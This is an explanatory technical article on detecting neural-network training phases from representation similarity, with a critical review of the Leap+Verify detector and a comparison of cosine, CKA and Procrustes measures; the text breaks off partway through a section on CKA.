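# Detecting training phases in neural networks from representation similarity

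## What a training phase is and how it can be measured

A training phase is a period of training in which a neural network changes in roughly one way, preceded or followed by a period in which it changes in another. Researchers can find the borders between phases in several ways. One that takes relatively little compute is to run the same inputs through the network at intervals, record the internal activity each input produces, and compare each recording with the previous one. They then label training "stable" where consecutive recordings hardly differ, "chaotic" where they differ a lot, and "transitional" in between. How useful these labels are depends on what "stable" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

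### Weights, checkpoints and representations

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights; the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 124 million. Training usually begins with random weights and repeats one operation thousands or millions of times. A batch of examples goes through the network from input to output, which is the forward pass, and a loss function turns the errors in the output into one number, the loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back towards the input and yields the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally an optimiser changes the weights in a direction that should lower the loss. In plain gradient descent the update is

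θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t),

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient and η for the learning rate. If the gradient for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, that weight drops by 0.2. Most language models use Adam or a relative of it, which also rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients.

The learning rate usually changes during training, following a schedule that sets it at each step. A common schedule raises it from near zero, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, trained language models on such a schedule, called Warmup-Stable-Decay, where "stable" refers only to the constant learning rate in the middle. Schedules matter for phase detection because a learning rate ten times smaller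 makes each step about ten times shorter. A network near the end of the decay therefore changes little between measurements, regardless of what else is happening in training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Some developers publish a series of checkpoints for each model, such as the 154 available for every model in the Pythia family of open language models. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) used the Pythia checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart to study how the weights change during training.

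Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, which is the layer's representation of the network's input. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) writes a network as f(x) = W·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation that reaches the last layer and the readout W turns it into a score for each possible answer. In a simple feed-forward network, φ(x) is the output of the next-to-last layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is the final hidden state, taken for instance at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Two networks with the same φ can give different answers if their readouts differ.

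Cosine similarity is the simplest way to compare two representations. It treats them as vectors and measures the angle between them. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because length doesn't affect the result, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0 because they are at right angles. To compare two checkpoints, one runs a fixed set of probe inputs through both and joins each checkpoint's representations into one long vector, called its activation fingerprint. The cosine similarity between the fingerprints of consecutive checkpoints is called the consecutive similarity, written s.

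### Four meanings of "stable"

When s stays close to 1 throughout a run, the representations change little from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the run is stable in the sense of movement. Even in this sense, a claim of stability has to specify the layer. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares checkpoints of three Pythia models, taken every 10,000 steps, with the last checkpoint of the same model. The first two layers reached their final state during the last third of training, and no other layer settled before the end.

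In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead call a network stable if a small change to its weights makes little difference to the finished network. They train a network up to some step, copy it, add a little noise to one copy, train both copies to the end on identical data in identical order, and measure how far apart they finish. That distance measures how sensitive the network was at the step where they copied it. Their image classifiers were very sensitive at the start, when changing a single weight could lead the copies to different solutions, but sensitivity had dropped sharply by 0.5% of the way through training.

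A third meaning of "stable" concerns the curvature of the loss surface. Gradient descent overshoots if the surface bends too sharply for the length of its steps. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, Kalra and colleagues put the limit at about 2/η in the most sharply curved direction, or 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Training is stable in this sense while the curvature is at or below the limit. In their language-model runs, the curvature, rescaled to suit the optimiser, stayed at this limit, known as the edge of stability, throughout the constant-rate ("stable") part of the schedule.

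Finally, people call a network stable when no new capability is appearing. Grokking is the standard example of a new capability appearing. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with a small transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. The network fits its training examples early, gets sums it has not seen wrong for many passes through the data, and then rather suddenly gets them right.

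A run can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that networks kept changing after they had become less sensitive to disturbances. In one of their image classifiers, a tiny disturbance before about step 2,500 led to a very different network later on, but the same disturbance after that point had far less effect. They also tracked a matrix that records, for each pair of inputs, how far a small training step on one would shift the output on the other, and it still drifted inside a narrow cone of directions. This drift was useful, since the final network generally did worse the earlier they switched to a simplified version of training that freezes the matrix.

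A network can also keep learning while its average loss stays flat or rises. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) trained small student networks to imitate a teacher network whose relevant input directions were known in advance. He used an idealised form of the optimiser Muon, whose steps do not shrink as the gradient shrinks. Near the edge of stability, the loss bounced between two values for thousands of steps while its average stayed flat or rose. The weights kept moving, and in all 33 configurations the directions that the student relied on had aligned with the teacher's or were still aligning. The result may not carry over to ordinary training, since momentum and the approximation that practical Muon uses disrupted the effect in deeper students.

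Grokking looks less sudden in a network's representations than in its test accuracy. Chou and colleagues measured representations and readout separately on several grokking tasks and found that the representations improved gradually during the long period when test accuracy was near chance. This improvement did not show in the network's answers because the readout had meanwhile been fitted to the training examples. A sharp change in capability therefore need not coincide with a sharp change in representations, so a detector that looks for sharp changes in representations can miss changes in capability.

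### Three families of measurement

Measuring representation similarity on probe inputs requires only forward passes. *Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) runs 100 fixed sentences through a language model every 50 training steps, computes s from the final hidden states and uses two thresholds to sort the result into three regimes. A run of 2,000 steps therefore means processing 4,000 sentences in total across 40 checkpoints, and each checkpoint can be labelled as soon as it is reached during training. Cosine is one of several similarity scores. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two sets of representations arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

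Second-order measures describe the curvature of the loss, and in their exact form they need second derivatives. The full matrix of these, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 1.5 × 10^16 entries for a model with 124 million weights. Iterative methods avoid writing it out and find its largest eigenvalue, the Hessian sharpness, by multiplying the matrix with one vector after another. Kalra and colleagues report that this can take hundreds of rounds and may fail to converge. Fast attention code often lacks second derivatives, and most studies have stayed near 10 million weights. Sharpness can be measured during training, but this requires extra computation. Kalra and colleagues' substitute, critical sharpness, estimates curvature from how far one can step along the current update before the loss rises. It takes five or six forward passes once the optimiser has computed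 the update, and they applied it to models with up to 7 billion weights. Using representation similarity instead of curvature therefore saves less computation than it did when exact sharpness was the only option.

Weight-space tests need extra training runs. One such test splits a network into two copies partway through training, trains both to the end, and checks whether the loss stays low along the straight line between their final weights. The largest rise in loss along that line is called the loss barrier. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced this form of the test in 2020, with copies that differ in the random order of their data. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats it on a 110-layer image classifier and finds the same pattern, in which later splits give lower loss along the line. Splitting at ten evenly spaced points,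 from the start to 90% of the way through, and training two copies from each takes as much compute as 11 complete runs. In the design of Kwok and colleagues, the undisturbed copy repeats the original run, which reduces the total to 5.5. Either way, the result is available only after the copies finish training, which is too late to adjust the original run.

### What phase labels are for

Training already produces a loss curve, so a phase label has to provide information that the curve does not. Hu and colleagues point out that the curve is ambiguous, since a bump in a language model's loss may come from a batch of gibberish or from the model acquiring a basic capability.

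One practical use of detecting phases is deciding when to save checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints and locates an abrupt change in its internal dynamics between steps 256 and 512. If checkpoints were saved only every 1,000 steps, the first one after initialization would come after that change. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) had to leave out the language model Bloom because its public checkpoints probably all come after the transition of interest. For its own GPT-2 models, the study saved a checkpoint at each doubling of the training data from 500,000 to 256 million tokens, and at even intervals after that. Labeling phases during training could trigger more frequent saves around a transition, although the label would always lag by at least one interval.

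Layer freezing also requires a way to decide when part of a network has stabilized. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) explains that the early layers of image networks learn edges and textures quickly, and engineers save computation if they stop updating a layer that has nothing left to learn. *TimelyFreeze* (2026) describes two rules for deciding when to freeze. AutoFreeze measures the size of a layer's accumulated update since the last check and scores the layer by the relative change in that size. A change from 10 to 9.5 gives a score of 0.05, and layers with low scores are frozen in order from the front. APF instead divides the running average of a weight's updates by the running average of their absolute sizes. A weight whose updates alternate between +1 and −1 scores close to zero and counts as settled, although it moves at every check. Kumar's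 student models were still improving while their loss oscillated, so oscillation may not mean that learning has ended.

McEntire wants to use the labels for weight prediction, which means extrapolating the weights some steps ahead and skipping the steps in between if the predicted weights do well on held-out data. This makes sense only where the weights follow a regular path. Wang and colleagues found that biases and normalisation parameters moved fairly predictably, but the large weight matrices did so only in small regions that shifted over time. One label for the whole network may be too coarse for this purpose.

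Other researchers want to know which points in training to examine closely. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) selects checkpoints by jumps in task accuracy and in the correlation of middle-layer activations, then traces which linguistic features appear or disappear between them. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* suggests that knowing the phases might also help developers steer a model away from unwanted outcomes.

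### Movement as a substitute for curvature and sensitivity

Consecutive similarity measures movement, but McEntire offers it as a proxy for a measure of sensitivity, the local Lyapunov exponent. This quantity, from the study of chaotic systems, is the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. There is some reason to think the proxy could work, because in one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, the fast early change and the high sensitivity both ended around steps 100 to 500. However, Kwok and colleagues note that similar representations do not guarantee that two networks lie in the same low-loss region of weight space.

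Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, gives a more direct reason for doubt. He took checkpoints of a small transformer learning modular addition, tripled the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps, and measured how much the test loss had shifted 500 steps after the checkpoint. This shift was reproducible for each checkpoint, and fifteen descriptors of the weights, the representations and the optimiser's state helped to predict it within a run. He then used the descriptors to pair checkpoints from separate runs that would respond alike. They did 16.1% better than loss and weight norm alone, but chance could explain this advantage, since 30% of placebo trials, in which the descriptors' extra information was shuffled between runs, did at least as well. The study covers one small task and did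 not test consecutive similarity. Still, it shows a difference between what a network looks like at a checkpoint and how it will react when training continues, and representation similarity measures only the first. It is therefore unclear whether forward passes on a fixed set of inputs can replace second derivatives and copies trained to the end, or whether they measure only movement.

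## A published detector and what its tests showed

McEntire's *Leap+Verify* describes a complete procedure for labelling training phases by representation similarity and tests the labels on one practical task, shortening training. The method comes from Automatically Scalable Computation, an architecture that speeds up ordinary computer programs by predicting their future states. One component identifies moments when a program is predictable, others predict its state some way ahead, and the program jumps forward if a prediction matches. In the version for neural networks, the phase detector identifies the moments and simple formulas extrapolate the weights.

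### From sentences to labels

Let a(t) be the activation fingerprint at step t, made up of the final hidden states for the 100 fixed sentences. The consecutive similarity, computed every 50 steps, is then

s(t) = a(t) · a(t−50) / (‖a(t)‖ ‖a(t−50)‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector. Two thresholds, τ_high and τ_low, turn the number into a label:

- stable if s(t) is above τ_high
- chaotic if s(t) is below τ_low
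- transition if it lies between them.

If the thresholds were 0.90 and 0.99, similarities of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.995 would be labeled chaotic, transition and stable. I made up these thresholds because McEntire gives no values, saying only that they come from initial training runs and are averaged over those runs' seeds (the numbers that fix each run's random choices). McEntire also doesn't specify whether a sentence contributes one hidden state or one for each of its tokens. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 entries, so the fingerprint has 76,800 entries in the first case and many times more in the second. Anyone repeating the procedure would need the code, which the paper links to.

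This signal takes less computation than Hessian sharpness or loss barriers, and McEntire also argues that representations reflect what a network does more directly than weights do. The argument is plausible, since many different settings of the weights compute the same function, although the final hidden states leave out the readout that turns them into answers. Keeping the sentences fixed also ensures that any change in s comes from the model, not the inputs.

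### The runs and their labels

McEntire trained two language models from random weights on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One was GPT-2, with 124 million weights and 12 layers. The other used the design of Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers. Both trained for 2,000 steps on sequences of 256 tokens, using AdamW (Adam with weight decay). The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00005 over the first 100 steps, then fell along a cosine curve. Each model had five runs with different seeds, and each run produced 40 checkpoints. The first checkpoint in each run has no label because it has no predecessor. The average counts, with standard deviations across seeds, were as follows.

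| Model | Chaotic | Transition | Stable | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 1.6 ± 1.7 | 24.0 ± 2.7 | 13.4 ± 3.2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 25.6 ± 0.5 | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 1 |

GPT-2 was stable at about a third of its checkpoints and almost never chaotic, while Qwen was chaotic at 64% of its checkpoints and hardly ever stable. McEntire calls this the paper's scale-dependent finding.

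The paper also reports that the change from chaotic to transition came within 50 steps of the same point in every run of a given model, and cites this as evidence that the boundaries depend on the optimisation problem rather than the random starting weights. Qwen's counts of chaotic checkpoints are consistent with the reported timing, but GPT-2's are not quite. If each GPT-2 run had a single block of chaotic checkpoints at the start, always ending within 50 steps of a common point, the five counts could differ by at most two, and their standard deviation could be at most about 1.1. The reported figure is 1.7, so some GPT-2 runs must have left the chaotic phase at clearly different times or returned to it later.

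In the abstract, McEntire extends the claim to the phase boundaries in general. The number of stable checkpoints in GPT-2 has a standard deviation of 3.2, or 160 steps, so the boundary between the transition and stable phases probably varied by much more than 50 steps. Even perfect agreement between runs would be hard to interpret, because they all shared a learning-rate schedule that could make the labels change at similar steps.

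The final validation loss is also odd, averaging 1.616 for GPT-2 and 0.810 for Qwen. A loss of 0.810 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 44%, which is far better than one would expect on Wikipedia text from a model that had random weights 2,000 steps earlier. Padding may explain this. If the training code filled short passages up to 256 tokens with a repeated filler token and counted the filler in the loss, those easily predicted tokens would pull the average down. McEntire doesn't describe how the loss was calculated, so this is a guess, but it matters because the same loss is used to decide which predictions count as successes.

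### Predicting the weights

The simplest of the three prediction methods is linear. It assumes that each weight will keep moving as it did over the last 50 steps, so that the predicted weights K steps ahead are

θ(t) + (K/50) · (θ(t) − θ(t−50)).

A weight that has risen from 0.30 to 0.32 would go to 0.322 for K = 5 and 0.33 for K = 25. A quadratic method uses a third checkpoint to allow for weights whose rate of change is increasing or decreasing, and a momentum method uses the averages of past gradients that Adam keeps.

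McEntire finished and saved each run before testing any predictions on it. The test loads the predicted weights into the model and measures their loss on held-out text. Under the strict criterion, a prediction succeeds if this loss is lower than the loss at the current checkpoint. Under a looser criterion, it succeeds if the two losses are within 5% of each other. The linear method had these success rates, in per cent:

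| | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 stable, strict | 24.3 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 transition, strict | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 stable, within 5% | 98.9 | 95.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 transition, within 5% | 99.1 | 97.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen transition, strict | 37.2 | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen transition, within 5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 |

Within GPT-2, linear extrapolation works better at checkpoints labeled stable than at those labeled transition. The strict rate at K = 5 is more than twice as high at stable checkpoints as at transition checkpoints, and the gap is large compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 6.8 and 3.8 points). The same is true of the 5% criterion at K = 25 (standard deviations of 2.6 and 9.8 points). At K = 5 and K = 10, nearly every prediction passes the 5% criterion regardless of label.

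This is the paper's best evidence that the labels mean something, but I would read it as modest, mostly because of the 5% criterion. The criterion compares the predicted weights with the current ones, so a "prediction" that left every weight unchanged would always pass. A pass therefore means only that the jump did little damage, which is a much weaker result than reaching the point where training would have led. A comparison with the loss that the model reached after K more steps of real training would be more informative.

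Stable checkpoints also have a built-in advantage. The length of a linear jump is a fixed fraction of the distance the weights covered over the last 50 steps. A checkpoint gets the label "stable" when its representations hardly moved over those same 50 steps, and its weights will often have moved less too, particularly once the learning rate has fallen. Its jump is then shorter and less likely to change the loss by 5%, whether or not the weights are following a regular path. McEntire does not compare jumps of equal length or check whether s predicts success any better than the size of the last weight change does, either of which could rule out this effect.

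The strict criterion avoids the problem of unchanged weights, since they would fail it. However, every success rate for linear extrapolation under it is well below one half, so extrapolating usually raised the loss, even over five steps at stable checkpoints. The savings would also be small, about 16 of 2,000 steps (13.4 × 0.243 × 5) for a GPT-2 run with one five-step attempt at each stable checkpoint. This is an estimate, because no run in the paper continued from predicted weights. McEntire chained several predictions from stable checkpoints and reports that the longer chains soon failed, but gives no rates.

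Wang and colleagues applied a stricter test of predictability to the Pythia checkpoints. They compared the direction of each weight's latest change with the direction of its change over the next five checkpoints. If the directions were random, they would agree half the time. In the large weight matrices of the 70-million-weight model, agreement soon dropped below one half and stayed there, so a weight that had just risen was more likely to fall than to keep rising. These results are compatible with McEntire's because the measurements span much longer intervals and begin at step 7,000, long after McEntire's runs end. However, Wang and colleagues' results make it risky to assume that weights become easier to extrapolate as training goes on.

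A method can also choose which predictions to apply without labelling phases. At least one earlier method did this, although McEntire writes that earlier methods applied their predictions unconditionally. In *Predictive Differential Training Guided by Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) keep a predicted change to a weight only if it points the same way as the optimiser's step and satisfies a limit on its size. They train the other weights as usual. They continued training from the accepted predictions and report reaching the ordinary optimiser's best loss in 10–40% less time. Their method accepts or rejects the prediction for each weight separately, whereas a phase label accepts or rejects predictions for the whole network at once.

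### The failure of momentum prediction

The momentum method gave the paper's most dramatic results. At K = 5, its average loss for GPT-2 was 201, compared with 1.64 for the unchanged checkpoints. At K = 100, the loss was 17,691. For Qwen, the corresponding losses were 142 and 2,468. A model that assigned equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.8. McEntire concludes that extrapolating from the optimiser's internal state is fundamentally unsuitable for predicting weights, because the jump is far too long.

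The printed formula suggests a simpler explanation. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. In the update rule that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, the new weight is

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α · m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and m and v include a correction for having started at zero. The ratio m/√v usually lies between −1 and 1, so one step moves a weight by at most about α. McEntire's formula for the momentum prediction is

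θ(t) + K · m / (√v + ε).

The printed formula has no learning rate, and its sign is reversed, so it points toward higher loss. With α at its peak of 0.00005, five ordinary steps can move a weight by about 0.00025, while the formula can move it by 5, which is 20,000 times as far. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's GPT-2 implementation, the model's weight matrices start with a standard deviation of 0.02 by default. A jump of 5 is 250 times that and would probably wreck the model.

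*XGrad* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2023) also predicts weights from the optimiser's state, and its formula has both the learning rate and the minus sign. It computes a gradient at the predicted weights, then restores the real weights and applies the update to those. With momentum-based gradient descent on a standard image task, predicting one to four steps ahead improved average accuracy by 0.98% over ordinary training. This shows that the optimiser's state has some use for prediction over a few steps, but not that one could jump 100 steps ahead.

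It is less certain that the experiments used the formula as printed. The quadratic method's printed formula adds this term to the linear prediction:

K(K − 50) / (2 · 50²) · (θ(t) − 2θ(t−50) + θ(t−100)).

At K = 50 the term is zero, so the quadratic and linear methods should give identical predictions. But for Qwen's transition checkpoints, 66.2% of linear predictions and 54.2% of quadratic predictions passed the 5% criterion at K = 50. A parabola through three checkpoints would have K + 50 in place of K − 50, so the code may well contain the right formula and the paper may have misprinted it. The momentum formula could be a misprint too. If the code did include the learning rate, though, changes of 0.00025 per weight seem too small to push the loss to 201.

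At GPT-2's stable checkpoints, the momentum method passed the strict criterion 10% of the time at each of K = 5, 10 and 25, even though the longest jump was five times the length of the shortest. Neither version easily explains this. McEntire suggests that a few jumps happened to land in a favourable region. I suspect the learning rate was missing when the experiments ran, but we would need the code to be sure. Either way, the linear results are unaffected, and those are the ones relevant to the phase labels.

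### Chaotic checkpoints, borrowed thresholds and missing comparisons

McEntire states that no predictor achieves meaningful success in the chaotic phase, and concludes that the main obstacle for larger models is how rarely they leave it. But the experiments tested predictions only at transition and stable checkpoints, so the claim about the chaotic phase is an assumption. For Qwen, it covers 25.6 of the 40 checkpoints. The runs saved all their checkpoints, so testing the claim would need no further training.

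The test might not come out as the paper assumes. At K = 5, the strict success rate of linear prediction was 37.2% at Qwen's transition checkpoints and 24.3% at GPT-2's stable ones. So the same label corresponds to quite different degrees of predictability in the two models, and some of Qwen's "chaotic" checkpoints might be as predictable as GPT-2's "transition" ones. McEntire attributes Qwen's higher rate to a smoother loss surface in larger models. That may be right, but the paper doesn't measure smoothness, and the two models differ in design as well as size.

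The thresholds are another possible cause of the difference. They come from GPT-2, and McEntire acknowledges that they may need recalibrating for larger models, whose similarities "tend to be higher overall". But higher similarities would make the stable label more likely, and Qwen almost never received it. Either Qwen was an exception to the tendency or something else in the set-up made its representations change faster. Without the similarity values or the thresholds, a reader can't tell how far Qwen was from the stable range.

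McEntire also names the short training runs as a limitation and expects longer ones to contain more stable checkpoints. This fairly answers the complaint that Qwen had too few stable checkpoints to test, only five across all seeds. It also weakens the paper's headline claim about scale, because the 64% chaotic share covers only Qwen's first 2,000 steps and may be a poor guide to a full training run.

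The labels were never checked against any other measure of training phases, and the stated limitations do not mention this. McEntire describes the detector as generalising earlier findings about the edge of stability and straight-line paths between trained copies, but the experiments do not measure Hessian sharpness, loss barriers, or the Lyapunov exponent for which s is supposed to be a proxy. Compute was not a major obstacle to testing loss barriers. A Qwen run took about 35 minutes on one A100 GPU, so a test with ten splits, which needs the compute of 11 full runs, would have taken about six and a half hours.

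## Choosing how to compare representations

McEntire's detector computes the raw cosine similarity between the final hidden states of consecutive checkpoints. A similar detector could use a different similarity score, pair of checkpoints or layer. Any of these choices can change the label given to a stretch of training.

### What each formula ignores

Let X be a table of the representations from one checkpoint, with a row for each of n probe inputs and a column for each of p neurons, and let Y be the same table for another checkpoint. In this notation, the raw cosine of the two activation fingerprints is

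cos(X, Y) = ⟨X, Y⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The other measures start by centring, which means subtracting from each column its average over the inputs. Call the centred tables A and B. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is

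CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖).

An equivalent but more intuitive way to calculate CKA starts with AAᵀ, a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs' representations. CKA is the cosine similarity between AAᵀ and BBᵀ, so it compares how the inputs are arranged relative to each other, not their positions.

Angular CKA is the angle whose cosine is CKA, running from 0 degrees for identical arrangements to 90 for unrelated ones. Procrustes distance rotates one set of representations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

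d(A, B) = min ‖A − BQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

The distance d can be computed without a search, using d² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) also defines an angular version, the angle whose cosine is ‖AᵀB‖\* / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores a shift of all inputs |
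|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes |
| Angular CKA | yes | yes | yes |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | yes |
| Angular Procrustes | yes | yes | yes |

In practice, the measures differ most in how they treat rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs produce the activation vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If training rotates all four vectors by 90 degrees, the raw cosine between each vector and its old position is 0. The vectors keep the same positions relative to each other, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

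Williams and colleagues point out that the neurons of one network have no counterparts in a separately trained one, so comparisons between such networks have to ignore rotation. Within a single run, neuron 5 is the same neuron at the next checkpoint, so the raw cosine is also meaningful. A rotation may not change the output, since the next layer can undo it. But the weights have to change for this to happen, and a method that extrapolates weights, like McEntire's, has to account for that change.

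Scale matters less often. If every activation doubles, the raw cosine and CKA between the original and doubled activations are both 1, but the Procrustes distance equals the Frobenius norm of the original centred activations. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) likewise distinguishes Procrustes distance, which depends on overall scale, from its angular version, which does not.

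An older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score for all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. With 100 sentences and 768 neurons, CCA would normally give any two GPT-2 checkpoints a perfect similarity score.

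### Which checkpoint and which layer

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one measures how fast the representations are changing, though the result depends on the spacing between checkpoints. Comparing each with the first measures how far the representations have moved since then. Comparing each with the last measures how far they are from their final state, but this is possible only after the run has finished.

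Comparing consecutive checkpoints can give a very different picture of a run from comparing checkpoints that are further apart. Suppose the fingerprint turns by 10 degrees between consecutive checkpoints, so their cosine similarity is always 0.985. If nine turns go in the same direction, the last fingerprint is at right angles to the first, and their similarity is 0. If the turns alternate in direction, the fingerprint never gets more than 10 degrees from where it started. A plot of consecutive similarities shows the same flat line in both cases.

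Angles are convenient because they satisfy the triangle inequality, so the angle between two checkpoints cannot exceed the sum of the angles along the way. Williams and colleagues note that existing measures based on CKA don't have this property. For example, CKA can be 0.87 between checkpoints 1 and 2, 0.87 between 2 and 3, and only 0.5 between 1 and 3. If distance is 1 − CKA, the two steps are about 0.13 each, but the distance from 1 to 3 is 0.5. The corresponding angles are 30, 30 and 60 degrees, so the two steps add up to the full distance. An angular measure is therefore better suited to summing the movement over a run.

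There isn't an obvious choice of layer either. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through training using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many rarely active components. They found that deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. The ITDA comparison of Pythia checkpoints showed something closer to the reverse, with only the first two layers settling before the end of training. The two studies differ in model, task and method, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. One forward pass produces every layer's representations, so recording several layers takes more storage but no extra passes.

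### Reading a similarity matrix

Comparing every checkpoint with every other gives a square matrix that contains all three reference points. Here is an invented example with five checkpoints.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
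| 5 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal is always 1. The entries next to the diagonal (0.95, 0.64, 0.96, 0.97) are the similarities between consecutive checkpoints. The first row compares each checkpoint with the first, and the last row compares each with the last. Checkpoints 1 and 2 form one block of high values and checkpoints 3 to 5 form another, because the similarity drops to 0.64 between checkpoints 2 and 3. If the representations had changed steadily, the values would fall gradually away from the diagonal without forming blocks.

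Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, made matrices like this for image classifiers trained for 4,000 passes through the data, mostly at a small constant learning rate. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-18, with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For each layer, they computed CKA between every pair of roughly 1,100 checkpoints, or over 600,000 pairs. On the main datasets, they averaged each score over four batches of 512 test images.

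They interpret the blocks as up to three phases, in which a network first learns general features, then memorises mislabelled or atypical examples, and finally keeps changing after it fits the training set perfectly. The blocks were clearer in the transformer than in ResNet-18, and clearer under plain gradient descent than under Adam. The transformer's layers also changed phase together, whereas in one ResNet-18 run only the first layer and the last of the network's four blocks of layers lined up with the phases. A detector that used only a middle layer of that ResNet could have missed phase borders that were visible in other layers.

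The match between blocks and phases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one of the phase borders isn't independent of the CKA diagrams. Sharon and Dar found no mathematical rule that located the start of memorisation in every experiment, so they marked it by hand with the diagrams in view. They placed the start of the third phase independently of CKA, at the point where training error fell below 0.001.

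The matrices did reveal a pattern that consecutive similarities would have hidden. In sufficiently wide convolutional networks that Sharon and Dar trained with Adam, the first layer eventually became more similar to its random starting state than to its state when test error was lowest. This layer changed in ways that mattered for classification but hardly affected CKA. Its CKA values were all high, which on their own would suggest that it barely changed. Sharon and Dar also trained a small linear classifier on the layer's output at each checkpoint and measured how often two such classifiers agreed across a grid of images. Agreement varied much more than CKA did, and it showed that the return towards the random state was temporary.

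### A shared mean can hide a complete change

Raw cosine similarity can stay high even when training replaces everything specific to each input, because the representations share a large mean. Centring fixes this by subtracting the mean. For example, suppose the representation of input i is m + z(i), where m is the average over all inputs and has length 3, and z(i) is the part specific to that input, has length 1 and is orthogonal to m. If training leaves m unchanged but replaces each z(i) with a vector of the same length that is orthogonal to both z(i) and m, the raw cosine between an input's old and new representations is 0.9. After centring, it is 0.

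The z(i) average to zero, so the products of m with them cancel when one sums over the inputs. For each input, the numerator of the cosine is then 9 from the shared mean plus 0 from the unrelated parts. The squared length of each representation is 9 + 1. The score is

s = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9,

although nothing that distinguished one input from another has survived. With a mean ten times as long as the input-specific part, the score would be 100/101, or 0.99.

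Raw cosine can also produce the opposite error. If m rotates by 90 degrees and every z(i) stays the same, the raw cosine is (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1, while CKA is 1. A detector using raw cosine could label this "chaotic" even though the only change was a constant that the next layer might cancel with its bias.

McEntire's formula has no centring step, so anyone repeating the procedure should first measure the length of the shared mean. Subtracting that mean at each checkpoint before taking the cosine removes its effect on the similarity and keeps the measure sensitive to rotation.

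### Few inputs inflate CKA

Standard CKA needs many inputs. If X and Y are unrelated representations whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is an input's dot product with itself. This is a sum of p squares, where p is the number of features in X, so it averages p. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different inputs, so it averages 0 and its square averages p.

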